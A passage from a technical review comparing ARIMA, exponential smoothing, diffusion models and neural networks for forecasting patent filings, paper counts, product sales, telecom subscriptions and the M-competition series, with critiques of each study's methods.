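Neither approach predicted the strong recovery in filings from 2010 onwards, after the recession. The ARIMA models, which used data ending in 2009, when filings had dipped, forecast a steady decline to 2014. The models with economic data forecast a decline followed by a partial recovery. GDP growth could have signalled the strong recovery only if the forecaster had predicted that growth, which was not possible by extending a straight line through the previous decade.

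Some of the ARIMA error was avoidable. Hingley and Dikta's equation has no constant, so with one round of differencing its long-run forecast is flat, although filings had risen in almost every year. The ARIMA forecasts for five years ahead were too low by an average of 7.7%. Hingley and Dikta complain of unrealistically flat or falling forecasts. A drift term would have been the obvious remedy, but they excluded the random walk with drift. They also excluded the naive forecast, because they required at least one autoregressive or moving-average term.

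AIC selected a different model for each of the first five windows, even though neighbouring windows share 19 of their 20 values. It then selected ARIMA(1,1,2) for the remaining eight. Without a constant, this model has the same form as damped-trend smoothing. Hingley and Dikta report that its nearly straight forecasts matched later filings rather well.

With both kinds of model fitted to all the data from 1987 to 2018, ARIMA's forecast for 2019 was 0.8% too low and the forecast from the model with economic data was 1.2% too low, even though the latter had half the estimated standard error. A single year is weak evidence of which model is more accurate.

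Several offices have moved away from ARIMA, according to the UK Intellectual Property Office's *Exploring approaches to forecasting IP demand* (2024). The European Patent Office (EPO) now uses ARIMA only to cross-check its main model, because ARIMA performed poorly in turbulent periods. The main model forecasts filings at national patent offices, then estimates how many will lead to an EPO application. The EU's trade mark and design office used ARIMA from 2016 to 2021 and was satisfied with it until the pandemic. It then switched to a vector autoregression, which forecasts several series together, including business and consumer confidence, from the past values of all of them.

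The World Intellectual Property Organization still uses ARIMA, along with a linear trend, on monthly data. It tried adding GDP but stopped because the forecasts did not improve. The European Patent Office ran a large annual survey of applicants' filing plans for 25 years. It ended the survey in 2021 because only about 35% of those invited responded and their stated intentions predicted filings poorly.

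Changes in the law can reduce a forecast's accuracy more than recessions can. In Spain, national patent applications fell from nearly 10,000 in 1986 to about 4,000 in 1988, after it adopted a stricter patent law and joined the European patent system. In *Use of prediction methods for patent and trademark applications in Spain*, Hidalgo and Gabaly fitted three models to the yearly counts from 1979 to 2009. They ranked an ARIMA(1,1,0) model on logarithms first, with an average error of 5.3%, compared with 12.9% for Holt's method and 13.3% for an AR(1) model.

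The UK Intellectual Property Office cites this work as evidence that ARIMA predicts better than an autoregressive model. But Hidalgo and Gabaly measured only the fit to past data and held none back for testing. Even for fit, the gap between ARIMA and Holt's method is suspicious. Holt's method had a level parameter of 1 and a trend parameter of 0.001, and the ARIMA model had an autoregressive coefficient of only 0.088. Both therefore forecast roughly the previous year's value each year, and neither could have predicted the collapse. Yet the largest error was 130% for Holt's method and 12% for ARIMA. The most likely explanation is that the software treated the collapse as an outlier in the ARIMA model only.

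The forecasts show the effect of differencing. The ARIMA model predicted 3,740, 3,738 and 3,737 applications for 2010 to 2012, which is nearly the same as the naive forecast. The AR(1) model, which has no differencing, predicted a rise because its forecasts return to a long-run mean. It estimated that mean at 5,716 applications a year, a level that Spain had not reached since the new law took effect.

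### Papers

Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond S-curves*, ran a much broader test, using monthly uploads to the preprint server arXiv in 148 subject categories. They treated each category as a technology and made two three-year forecasts for it. One used the first third of the series, to imitate an emerging technology, and the other used the first two thirds, to imitate an established one.

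Over all 296 forecasts, S-curves and ARIMA had similar median errors, 36% and 38%. The mean error was 985% for S-curves and 50% for ARIMA, because S-curve forecasts were occasionally extremely inaccurate. When a category has been flat so far, the fitting program can place the start of the S-curve's steep section just after the last data point. This improves the fit slightly but forecasts very rapid growth.

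Glavackij and colleagues also trained a recurrent neural network, a type of model designed for sequences. They tested it on about 15 categories that they had kept out of its training. These are the percentage errors of all three methods on those categories:

| | S-curve | ARIMA | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging, median | 42.9 | 51.5 | 31.6 |
| Emerging, mean | 5,876 | 60.2 | 42.6 |
| Established, median | 22.9 | 26.7 | 24.9 |
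| Established, mean | 35.2 | 49.7 | 39.0 |

Dividing by small counts explains only part of the huge mean error for S-curves. Their root-mean-square error in the emerging cases was also large, averaging 478 papers a month compared with 13 for ARIMA. Glavackij and colleagues recommend ARIMA over S-curves, which is sensible for a new field because it guards against absurd forecasts. For established fields, however, the S-curve had the lowest mean and median errors of the three methods.

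ARIMA would probably have done better with a different specification. Glavackij and colleagues used ARIMA(1,0,1) for every category because other orders failed to converge on some of the shorter series. This model does not difference the data, although they note that three categories they plotted were clearly not stationary. They also report that ARIMA sometimes projected accelerating growth when growth was about to slow. A stationary ARIMA(1,0,1) cannot project accelerating growth, so some of the fitted coefficients were presumably outside the stationary range. A random walk with drift would have converged even on the short series.

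Glavackij and colleagues divided the data by category and not by date, so the neural network was trained on other categories' uploads from the same years it was later tested on. No real forecaster would have that data. If uploads grew across the whole server in those years, the network's training data already included that growth, while the ARIMA models used only the past of the category they were forecasting. The network's lead of 18 percentage points in emerging fields may therefore be partly due to its access to data from the test years.

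Neural networks also did best in the test on robotics papers. Gui and Xu, in *Technology Forecasting Using Deep Learning Neural Network* (2021), used a program to sort papers into eight research areas and counted them by year. Their method splits each series into several components, forecasts each with a neural network and adds the forecasts. Tsai and colleagues report that its errors were smaller and less variable than those of ARIMA and two simpler networks. Each area had 21 yearly values for fitting and three for testing, which is very little data for training or judging a neural network. Authors who introduce a method usually find that it performs best, as most of those in the review did, partly because they put more work into tuning it than into the alternatives.

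The biomedical test has a similar weakness. Widodo and colleagues (2011) counted PubMed papers that used terms related to apnea, and compared Holt's method and Holt-Winters with several machine-learning methods. They found that machine learning could do better when its parameters started from suitable values. A forecaster has to choose those values without seeing the outcome, so the result shows machine learning's potential more than the accuracy a forecaster would have achieved with it. The term "machine learning" is also broad, since nine of its 19 uses in Tsai and colleagues' tally were linear regressions, and Widodo and colleagues' machine-learning methods included one.

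### What a count can show

A growing count of papers or patents shows that more people are publishing or seeking patents in a field, which often accompanies technical progress. Glavackij and colleagues cite research in which trends appeared in scientific papers four to five years earlier than in patents, and nine years earlier than in news articles and web searches. A good forecast of papers might therefore help predict patents.

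A patent count does not measure how much a technology has improved. A minor variation and a breakthrough each add one patent, although a small share of patents accounts for most of the economic value. Patenting can also slow while a technology keeps improving, for example if inventors turn to secrecy or a few firms make large improvements that need few patents.

Counts also depend on how researchers define the field. Oliveira and colleagues found GMAW patents by searching abstracts for phrases such as "metal inert gas", and excluded any abstract that mentioned cold metal transfer. A different search would have produced a different series, and perhaps a different method would have forecast it best. The arXiv categories range from narrow specialities to the whole of machine learning, so a category's total can stay steady while one topic within it grows and another shrinks. Uploads can also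 grow because researchers in a field have started to post preprints, even if they are doing no more research than before.

Institutions affect counts too. The laser patent series used by You and colleagues counts patents when the US patent office grants them, so a backlog of applications or a wave of newly hired examiners changes the series without any change in invention. ARIMA cannot distinguish these effects from changes in invention, so if the backlog has been growing for five years, the model will project its effect forwards as part of the technology's trend.

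### Direct measures of performance

Spacecraft lifespan is the only measure of technical performance on which any of the 25 studies tested a fitted ARIMA or smoothing model. Howell and colleagues (2021) collected the lifespans of deep-space missions from the first ones to the present and held out 15% of the data. Tsai and colleagues report that ARIMAX, which adds outside variables, predicted lifespans better than ARIMA. The series is awkward for either method because missions launch at unequal intervals and the newest ones have incomplete values until the spacecraft fail. Lifespan also depends on more than technology, since a probe sent to crash into a comet has a short life by design.

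Other studies in the review forecast performance with different methods. Zhang and colleagues (2019) fitted exponential growth to the number of transistors on processors from 1970 to 2014, and all the values up to 2018 fell within their prediction intervals. This is reassuring only if the intervals were narrow enough to be useful, since very wide intervals would contain almost any value.

Sood and colleagues (2012) tested ten methods on 25 technologies, including computer memory, printers, batteries and lighting, and held out the last five years of data. Their own "step and wait" model, designed for performance that stays flat for a while and then jumps, was the most accurate. It beat exponential growth, S-curves and a naive forecast.

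ARIMA models handle such jumps badly at short horizons. Suppose the best available performance improves by 30% once every five years and does not change in between. A random walk with drift, fitted to the logarithms, forecasts growth of about 5% every year. Next year's forecast will be 5% too high if there is no jump and 19% too low if there is one. A normal prediction interval will also include declines, although a record cannot fall. Over ten years, the steady rate and the two expected jumps lead to the same value, so the long-range forecast can still be good.

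## Tests on sales, subscribers and network traffic

Sales, subscriber and traffic series usually have enough observations to estimate seasonal patterns. For example, ten years of monthly sales include ten Decembers, enough to estimate how much higher sales usually are in December than in other months.

Many products go through launch, rapid growth, saturation and replacement within a few years, and the trend differs at each stage. Suppose 10 million households will eventually own a device that lasts five years. Sales might climb past 3 million a year while the device spreads, then fall to about 2 million a year once every household has one and buys only replacements. A forecast that extends the earlier upward trend would miss this fall. Subscriber counts level off instead, then shrink if customers move to a newer service.

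### Console sales in Italy

*Forecasting the sales of console games for the Italian market* (Rossetti, 2019) compared Holt-Winters with a damped trend against seasonal ARIMA. The data were monthly sales of Microsoft, Sony and Nintendo consoles and handhelds, which peaked sharply every December. Rossetti fitted both models to 143 months of data, up to September 2017, and forecast the next twelve months. Combining the three makers' sales probably made the series easier to forecast, since one maker's launch can offset another's decline.

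| | Holt-Winters, damped | Seasonal ARIMA |
|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 18.0% | 14.5% |
| Root-mean-square error | 23,300 units | 23,000 units |
| Months with the smaller error | 7 | 5 |
| Error in the total for the year | 2.8% too high | 3.7% too low |

Rossetti concluded that ARIMA was the better model, but its lower MAPE comes entirely from October and March, when Holt-Winters forecast far too many sales. Over the other ten months, Holt-Winters had a MAPE of 11.4% and ARIMA 12.0%.

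Both models had their largest error in units in November, when sales were 196,000 and the forecasts were 141,000 and 133,000. Both then overestimated December sales. Over the two months combined, the forecasts were only 4% to 5% too low, so some customers may have bought earlier than usual, perhaps because of a launch or a sale. Either model would have worked well for planning the season's total stock, but a retailer who used one to schedule monthly deliveries would have run short in November.

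The comparison is also slightly biased towards ARIMA. Rossetti tried two ARIMA models and kept the one with better accuracy measures, although the other had slightly better information criteria. If those accuracy measures came from the twelve test months, as they seem to have, the test was not fully out of sample. Rossetti did not report a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same month a year earlier. It might have been nearly as accurate as the fitted Holt-Winters model, whose seasonal parameter of 0.90 meant that its seasonal factors came almost entirely from the previous year.

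### Telephone circuits

A much larger test covers 261 monthly series, each counting the telephone circuits of one type in service in one locality of a single US state. *Generalising about univariate forecasting methods* (Fildes, Hibon and colleagues, 1998) found that the robust trend was the most accurate method on these series. The robust trend is a random walk with drift that estimates the drift from the median monthly change instead of the mean, with some adjustments.

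The median helps when a series has a steady trend and occasional large jumps. Suppose a locality's count changes by −3, −2, −3, +40, −2, −3 and −2 circuits over seven months, and the 40 comes from a one-time reclassification. The mean monthly change is +3.6 and the median is −2. Projected over a year, the mean gives a rise of 43 circuits and the median gives a fall of 24.

The series suited this method unusually well. Gardner and Diaz-Saiz (2008), in *Exponential smoothing in the telecommunications data*, plotted them and found that about two thirds declined steadily, although nearly all contained outliers. About a quarter rose at first and then abruptly began to fall. The remaining 25 or so series had jumps and other breaks.

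Gardner and Diaz-Saiz suspected that the original study had fitted the smoothing methods badly. They refitted them with three changes: a finer search for the smoothing parameters, removal of the early data from series that had reversed direction, and minimising absolute errors instead of squared ones. They also tried simple smoothing with a constant drift, which works like Holt's method with a trend that never changes. These are the average percentage errors over five forecast dates:

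| Method | 1 month | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust trend | 1.1 | 4.0 | 7.5 | 11.8 |
| Simple smoothing with drift | 1.2 | 4.0 | 7.6 | 11.7 |
| Damped trend, refitted | 1.2 | 4.4 | 8.3 | 13.0 |
| Holt, refitted | 1.3 | 4.8 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Holt, original | 1.4 | 5.3 | 9.8 | 15.1 |
| Damped trend, original | 1.4 | 5.8 | 12.3 | 19.0 |

The choice of method hardly matters one month ahead, but at 18 months the worst method's error is 7 percentage points larger than the best's. ARIMA also did poorly in the original study, and Gardner and Diaz-Saiz did not refit it.

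Refitting improved the damped trend most. Its average error over all 18 horizons fell from 9.7% to 7.8% with the better parameter search, to 7.2% without the irrelevant early data and to 6.8% when the fit minimized absolute errors. These choices matter more here than they did on Chatfield's seven series because outliers are common and a series that rises and then falls leads the program to damp a trend that is now steady.

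Smoothing with drift did well for much the same reason as the robust trend. In about 40% of the series, the best smoothing parameter was 1, which turns the method into a random walk with drift, the model Farmer and Lafond used for technology costs. It performed best here under similar conditions, with trends that rarely changed after the early reversals.

The retest favoured the smoothing methods in two ways. Gardner and Diaz-Saiz tried several versions of each on the same test data, and they removed early data partly because they knew demand for these circuits was falling. The robust trend did as well without either advantage. But on a more varied set of 1,001 series, Fildes and colleagues found that simple smoothing and the damped trend beat the robust trend. In *Commentaries on "Generalizing about univariate forecasting methods"*, a set of replies by Armstrong, Koehler and colleagues,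 Armstrong criticised the study for not dividing its series into more types, which would have shown more precisely when each method works.

Fildes and colleagues also found that re-estimating the smoothing parameters at every forecast date worked better than estimating them once, and that both worked better than taking values from the literature. Fixed values performed well, however, when the researchers chose them by looking across all the series. A firm with hundreds of similar products could do the same, especially for products with short histories.

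### Daily and weekly cycles in network traffic

Network traffic has both a daily and a weekly cycle, and standard Holt-Winters can follow only one of them.

Suppose an office network carries 800 megabits per second at noon on weekdays and 300 at noon on weekends. If a model with only a daily cycle adapts quickly, it forecasts about 800 for Saturday, which is far too high, and about 300 for Monday, which is far too low. If it adapts slowly, its forecasts fall between the two levels every day, too low on weekdays and too high on weekends. A model with a 168-hour cycle handles weekends correctly, but it gets only one observation a week for each hour of the cycle, so it takes weeks to adjust if, say, the nightly backup moves from midnight to 3 a.m.

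James Taylor's extension of Holt-Winters keeps a seasonal factor for each hour of the day, $D$, and another for each hour of the week, $W$. Its multiplicative forecast for hourly data is

$$\hat{y}_{t+h|t} = (\ell_t+h\,b_t)\,D_{t+h-24}\,W_{t+h-168}$$

for horizons up to a day. If the level is 500, the noon factor is 1.4 and the factor for Saturday noon is 0.43, the forecast is 500 × 1.4 × 0.43 = 301. The daily factors update every day, so the model learns about the moved backup sooner. A seasonal ARIMA model can likewise include terms at lags of 24 and 168 hours.

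Any of these models should have to beat a forecast that repeats the value from the same hour a week earlier. That forecast already includes the daily and weekly cycles, so without this comparison, a method can look good merely because it allows for weekends.

The cycles account for most of the change in traffic over the next few hours or days, which is the forecast an operator needs for routing traffic or detecting faults. An operator ordering equipment a year ahead mainly needs to forecast growth. An hourly model would need 8,760 steps to forecast that far, and a small error in its hourly trend would accumulate at every step, as it did for daily Bitcoin prices. It is safer to take the traffic in the busiest hour of each month and forecast those values twelve steps ahead. The busiest hour is also more useful than the average, because a link that is half empty on average can still be overloaded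 every evening.

*Forecasting Network Traffic* (Ferreira, Ravazzi and colleagues, 2023) surveys methods ranging from ARIMA and seasonal ARIMA to neural networks. Neural networks are more likely to forecast well here than on the 21 yearly values in the robotics test, because traffic logged every five minutes for a few months provides tens of thousands of points. But a few months of data contain little evidence about growth from year to year.

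### Forecasting adoption near a ceiling

Diffusion models describe how a product spreads through a population, and they include a ceiling, the number of people who will ever adopt it. In the Bass model, which Frank Bass used in the late 1960s to predict the peak of colour television sales, $N$ people out of an eventual $M$ have adopted so far, and new adoptions per period are

$$\left(p+q\frac{N}{M}\right)(M-N)$$

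Here $p$ is the rate at which people adopt on their own, and $q$ measures how strongly earlier adopters influence the rest. As $N$ approaches $M$, the second bracket shrinks to zero and growth stops. The logistic curve is the case with $p$ = 0 and grows fastest at half its ceiling. The Gompertz curve grows fastest at 37% of its ceiling and then slows more gradually.

Suppose the share of households that own a device is 24%, 34%, 45%, 56%, 66% and 74% in six successive years, following a logistic curve with a ceiling of 90%. Holt's method with both parameters at 0.7, starting from the second year with a trend of 10, ends year 6 with a level of 74.8 and a trend of 9.2. It has barely registered the slowdown. The table shows its forecasts and two damped versions that start from the same level and trend:

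| Year | Actual share | Holt | Damped, $\phi$ = 0.8 | Damped, $\phi$ = 0.62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 79 | 84.0 | 82.2 | 80.6 |
| 8 | 83 | 93.3 | 88.1 | 84.1 |
| 9 | 86 | 102.5 | 92.8 | 86.3 |
| 10 | 87 | 111.7 | 96.6 | 87.7 |
| 11 | 88 | 120.9 | 99.6 | 88.6 |

Holt's forecast is 5 points too high after one year and exceeds 100% after three. Damping with a $\phi$ of 0.8 removes about two thirds of the error in year 11, but the forecasts still head for 112%. The last column does well because its damping parameter comes from the ceiling. A damped trend levels off at $\ell_t+b_t\,\phi/(1-\phi)$, and setting this equal to a ceiling $S$ gives

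$$\phi=\frac{S-\ell_t}{S-\ell_t+b_t}$$

With $S$ = 90, this is 15.2/24.4, or 0.62. A logistic curve fitted to the six values would also do well, because the data are logistic and have no noise.

With real data the forecaster has to estimate the ceiling, and early data contain very little information about it. Before the curve bends, a product that will stop at 60% of households looks almost the same as one that will reach everyone. On the example curve, the share is 4.27% four years before year 1, 10.73% two years before it and 24.20% in year 1. A logistic curve through these three points has the correct ceiling of 90%. If a survey overstates the last share by 5%, as 25.4%, the estimated ceiling rises to 164%, and if it understates the share by 5%, the estimate falls to 61%. With a curve through years 3, 5 and 7, the same errors in the year 7 share give ceilings of 107% and 80%. More data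 points would reduce these errors, but the estimate would still be much less reliable before the bend than after it.

The choice of curve is uncertain too. Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological forecasting*, counted 29 models proposed for such data and chose among them by both their fit to the past and the stability of their forecasts. Their later chapter, *Forecasting the Diffusion of Innovations*, concludes that no single diffusion model is best for every process and that simpler ones tend to forecast better. It also calls a fixed ceiling estimated from the data a difficult benchmark to beat. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (2026) surveys some extensions that add prices or successive generations of a product. These address real weaknesses of the basic curve, but they require estimating more parameters from series that are often too short to estimate the ceiling.

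### Combining the methods on broadband data

Since ARIMA follows recent growth and a diffusion curve allows for the ceiling, a forecaster might combine them. Christodoulos, Michalakelis and Varoutas (2010), in *Forecasting with limited data*, did so for the number of broadband and mobile subscriptions relative to world population. They forecast the next two half-years with ARIMA, added those forecasts to the data as if they had happened, fitted a logistic curve to the longer series, and used the curve's values for the same two half-years as the final forecast. The average percentage errors over the year ahead were:

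| Data up to | Broadband: ARIMA | Logistic | Combined | Mobile: ARIMA | Logistic | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2006 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 4.33 | 0.11 |
| End of 2006 | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.73 | 0.06 |
| Mid-2007 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| End of 2007 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.14 |

For broadband, ARIMA forecasts were much better than those from the logistic curve while growth was fast, but slightly worse once growth had begun to slow. Every ARIMA model differenced the data twice, so its forecasts extended the latest growth and tended to be too high as growth slowed. A logistic curve fitted early tends to forecast too low. Combining the two forecasts helps because their errors partly cancel.

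The errors are tiny partly because of how the data were made, however. The source had only yearly figures, so Christodoulos and colleagues interpolated the mid-year ones. If penetration is 4% at the end of 2005 and 5% at the end of 2006, linear interpolation gives 4.5% for mid-2006. A forecaster who starts there and adds the latest half-year change gets exactly 5% for the end of 2006. But the 4.5% was calculated from that 5%, which nobody knew in mid-2006. This problem affects two of the four starting dates in each half of the table. Christodoulos and colleagues say that ARIMA needs at least 16 to 20 observations. Interpolation gave them 21, but these contain no more information than the original 11.

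In a second study, *On the combination of exponential smoothing and diffusion forecasts*, Christodoulos, Michalakelis and Varoutas (2011) used the damping method from the worked example. They fitted a diffusion curve, took its ceiling, and chose $\phi$ so that a damped trend would level off there. They set both smoothing parameters to 0.7 because other values gave nearly the same long-term forecasts. These are the average percentage errors for broadband in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in tests that all ended in June 2009:

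| Months ahead | Logistic | Damped to logistic ceiling | Gompertz | Damped to Gompertz ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| 12 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| 18 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| 24 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 7.2 | 4.7 |
| 30 | 10.9 | 2.0 | 5.2 | 5.1 |

At every horizon, the damped trend was more accurate than the curve that supplied its ceiling, and the same was true for the United States. One likely reason is that the damped trend starts from the latest data, while a fitted curve can already be above or below them. That advantage should shrink as the horizon lengthens, as it does for Gompertz, and Christodoulos and colleagues note that the damped trend's very long forecasts are nearly the same as the curve's.

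Comparing errors only within a row is safest, because the study's percentage errors do not match its absolute errors at the longer horizons. For example, it reports the logistic curve's average error at 30 months as both 0.55 percentage points and 10.9%, but 0.55 points is about 3% of a penetration rate near 20%. The data also include interpolated values. Because the study includes no ordinary damped trend with $\phi$ estimated from the data, its results cannot show how much of the improvement came from knowing the ceiling and how much from smoothing alone.

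Other comparisons don't settle which approach is better. Christodoulos and colleagues cite a 1994 study by Gottardi and Scarso that found an asymmetric logistic curve more accurate than ARIMA. But Meade and Islam objected that many of its series measured production or consumption, which need not follow an adoption curve. *On the application of Machine Learning in telecommunications forecasting* (Petre and Varoutas, 2022) compares diffusion models, ARIMA and a recurrent neural network on broadband in every OECD country. It calls ARIMA a good alternative to diffusion models and the neural network promising.

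At long horizons, the choice of ceiling matters more than combining methods. Christodoulos and colleagues forecast OECD broadband penetration four years ahead, for mid-2013, and got 25.3% from the logistic curve and 30.0% from the Gompertz curve. Damping towards each curve's ceiling changed these forecasts only to 25.7% and 28.3%. Penetration kept rising long after 2013, reaching 32 fixed broadband subscriptions per 100 people in 2019 and 36.5 at the end of 2024, according to IT-Online.

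Information from outside the series can help set such a ceiling. A household usually needs only one fixed line, so with an average of 2.5 people per household, full coverage would mean about 40 lines per 100 people, plus business lines.

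## How the methods compare with others on thousands of series

Most tests on technology data cover only a handful of series, too few to distinguish methods whose errors differ by 5% or 10%. Forecasting competitions can measure gaps that small because they use thousands of series, mostly from business and economics. Spyros Makridakis has organised the best-known ones, which grew out of his 1979 study with Michèle Hibon. They found that simple methods forecast 111 series about as well as complex ones. One person had run every method in that study, so in the first competition a specialist ran each method.

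| Competition | Series | Longest horizon |
|---|---|---|
| M1, 1982 | 1,001 | 6 years, 8 quarters or 18 months |
| M3, 2000 | 3,003 | The same |
| M4, 2018 | 100,000 | The same, plus 13 weeks, 14 days or 48 hours |
| M5, 2020 | 42,840 | 28 days |

### Results from M1 to M5

*The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods* (Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues, 1982) compared 24 methods. Box-Jenkins modelling took more than an hour per series, so the specialists applied it to only every ninth series, 111 in all. On these series, compared with simple exponential smoothing of seasonally adjusted data, Holt's method ranked on average 0.23 places better, Holt-Winters 0.17 places better and Box-Jenkins 0.09 places worse. None of these differences exceeded the 0.36 places needed for significance at the 1% level.

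The 20 yearly series among the 111 gave a clearer result. Holt's method ranked 2.2 places better than simple smoothing, a statistically significant difference, while Box-Jenkins ranked 1.1 places better, just short of significance. Simple smoothing forecasts a flat line, which misses more change when each step is a whole year.

Ranks don't show how large the errors were. In *The Accuracy of Alternative Extrapolation Models* (Armstrong and Lusk, 1983), a collection of commentaries on M1, Robert McLaughlin calculated how much of the change in 68 monthly series each method had predicted. Over horizons of up to a year, the naive forecast was off by an average of 20%. The best method reduced this by 38%, to about 12%, but most of the gain came from predicting seasonal changes. Once McLaughlin seasonally adjusted the naive forecast too, only six of the 15 methods beat it.

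Makridakis and Hibon (2000), in *The M3-Competition*, reported the results of a competition that tripled the number of series and included commercial forecasting programs. Hyndman later recalculated the errors and added two automatic procedures from the R language, ETS and ARIMA:

| Method | sMAPE | MASE |
|---|---|---|
| Theta | 12.8% | 1.39 |
| Average of ETS and automatic ARIMA | 12.8% | 1.40 |
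| ForecastPro (commercial) | 13.1% | 1.47 |
| ETS | 13.1% | 1.43 |
| Automatic ARIMA in R | 13.6% | 1.45 |
| Automatic Box-Jenkins, original entry | 13.7% | 1.54 |
| Autobox (commercial ARIMA), three entries | 13.8% to 15.5% | 1.51 to 1.69 |

For seasonal series, MASE here divides the forecast error by the average error of repeating the value from a year earlier. R's automatic ARIMA had an sMAPE half a percentage point higher than that of ETS, a relative difference of about 4%. Both procedures had an advantage over the original M3 entries because their developers finished them after the M3 outcomes were public. EViews (2015), a vendor of statistical software, ran its own versions of both methods on the same data. Exponential smoothing beat ARIMA on slightly more than half of the series, and an average of the two forecasts beat both.

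M4 was large enough to show how close the standard methods are. These are the organisers' figures for all 100,000 series:

| Method | sMAPE | MASE |
|---|---|---|
| Winner (smoothing plus a neural network) | 11.4% | 1.54 |
| Theta | 12.3% | 1.70 |
| Average of simple, Holt and damped smoothing | 12.6% | 1.66 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 12.7% | 1.67 |
| Damped trend | 12.7% | 1.68 |
| ETS | 12.7% | 1.68 |
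| Simple smoothing | 13.1% | 1.89 |
| Naive, seasonally adjusted | 13.6% | 1.91 |
| Holt | 13.8% | 1.77 |

ARIMA, the damped trend and ETS were almost equally accurate. Holt's undamped trend was much less accurate, and its sMAPE was higher than even the naive forecast's. The winner, Slawek Smyl of Uber, used Holt-Winters-style equations for each series' level and seasonality, and a neural network trained on many series at once to predict the rest. His method's sMAPE was 10% lower than ARIMA's. The runner-up also used the older methods, combining forecasts from nine of them, including ARIMA and ETS, with a program trained to weight the forecasts according to the features of each series.

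The M5 data were less suited to methods that model one series at a time. They covered daily unit sales at ten Walmart stores, from single products up to the total for all stores, together with prices and a calendar of events. The best of the organisers' 24 benchmarks, which included versions of ARIMA, used exponential smoothing to forecast each product and then added up the forecasts. The winning entry averaged decision-tree models trained across products, and its scaled, revenue-weighted error was 22% lower than this benchmark's. The improvement was 53% for total sales but only 3% for single products in single stores, where most of the variation is noise. About 7.5% of the more than 5,500 teams beat the smoothing benchmark.

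### Why ARIMA's extra flexibility did not help

ARIMA includes simple smoothing, Holt's method and the damped trend as special cases, so with unlimited data it should never do worse than them. With real data, the forecaster has to estimate the coefficients, and estimating $k$ coefficients from $n$ observations raises the variance of a one-step forecast error by a factor of roughly $1+k/n$. With 20 observations, the factor is 1.05 for one coefficient and 1.25 for five, so the larger model needs a shock variance 16% lower than the smaller model's to forecast equally well.

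Choosing the orders adds further error, because a different sample would often lead to a different choice. In their 1997 study of the Box-Jenkins procedure, Makridakis and Hibon ran an automatic version, which searches for the orders, on all 1,001 M1 series. Using the same model for every series, whether AR(1), AR(2) or ARMA(1,1), on seasonally adjusted data gave forecasts at least as accurate as those from the full procedure. (ARMA is ARIMA without the differencing step.) A model whose residuals failed the test for randomness could forecast as well as one whose residuals passed.

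Makridakis and Hibon changed one step of the procedure at a time and found that the treatment of trend mattered most. Adjusting for seasonality beforehand and taking logarithms or powers each helped slightly, but the only statistically significant gain came from the transformations at 18 periods ahead. Replacing differencing with a straight trend line made forecasts a little worse at short horizons and a little better at long ones. Four ways of weakening the projected trend, including the damped trend and a flat projection from simple smoothing, all consistently beat differencing. With the trend weakened, ARMA models became slightly more accurate than the smoothing methods.

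So the smoothing methods had won largely because of their assumptions about trends, not because of how they weighted past data. An ARIMA(1,1,2) model can also damp a trend, but a forecaster using the Box-Jenkins procedure has to identify the damping from the data, while one who picks the damped smoothing method imposes it from the start. Makridakis and Hibon compared all their variants on the same held-out values, so the best variant will look somewhat better than it is. However, M4 supports their explanation with new data. Damping reduced the sMAPE of Holt's method from 13.8% to 12.7%, more than the gap between ARIMA and any other standard method except Holt's.

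### How defenders of Box-Jenkins replied

Paul Newbold, who had found Box-Jenkins more accurate than smoothing in a 1974 comparison with Clive Granger, objected that M1 had not tested forecasting as people practise it. In the commentaries that Armstrong and Lusk collected, he noted that 22 of the 24 methods had run with no human involvement, whereas a sensible forecaster would plot the data, look for outliers and use what they knew about the subject. Newbold had also seen ARIMA forecast much less accurately than smoothing methods that were special cases of ARIMA, often because an outlier had led the analyst to choose the wrong model orders.

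Michael Geurts added that two experienced analysts would probably choose different models from the same plots, so M1's analysts may not have chosen the best ones. But he also suggested that the 1974 study might have used a poor version of smoothing, or series that happened to suit ARIMA. *Why didn't Box-Jenkins win (again)* (1983), from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, blamed the data. Many of the 111 series were very short, had obvious structural changes or contained little autocorrelation for a model to use. It concluded that if such series are typical, extrapolation will often fail whatever the method.

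These replies explain ARIMA's results but give forecasters little reason to prefer it, since real series also have outliers and breaks. Later evidence also weakened the argument from skill. Makridakis and Hibon found that an automatic program was about as accurate on the 111 series as the specialists who had modelled each one by hand. In the small M2 competition, forecasters could ask the participating companies about their data, but Box-Jenkins still lost to simple smoothing. According to Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos (2020), M2 was the third comparison in a row, after the 1979 study and M1, in which simple models beat ARIMA.

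Automation therefore reduced the labor ARIMA required more than it improved its accuracy. ARIMA had needed an hour of expert time per series, but the automated version could run on all 100,000 series in M4, where it did as well as ETS. On M3, the automatic ARIMA procedure in R had an sMAPE only 0.15 points lower than that of the automatic Box-Jenkins entry of 2000, although its MASE was 6% lower.

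### Theta and the value of averaging

Assimakopoulos and Nikolopoulos developed the Theta method, which had the lowest sMAPE in M3. The standard version removes any seasonality and fits a straight line, $a+bt$, to the data. It then creates a second series in which every deviation from the line is twice as large:

$$z_t = 2y_t-(a+bt)$$

The method extends the line, forecasts $z_t$ with simple smoothing, and averages the two. If $\ell_n$ is the smoothed level of $z_t$ after $n$ observations, the forecast is

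$$\hat{y}_{n+h|n}=\tfrac12\left[a+b(n+h)\right]+\tfrac12\,\ell_n$$

The second term is the same at every horizon, so the forecast rises by $b/2$ per period. Theta is therefore equivalent to simple smoothing with a drift of half the fitted slope. Like damping, halving the slope is a compromise between continuing the trend and ignoring it, but the halved trend continues indefinitely.

Averaging the forecasts of different methods works for a similar reason. If two unbiased forecasts have the same error variance $\sigma^2$ and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the error variance of their average is

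$$\sigma^2\,\frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

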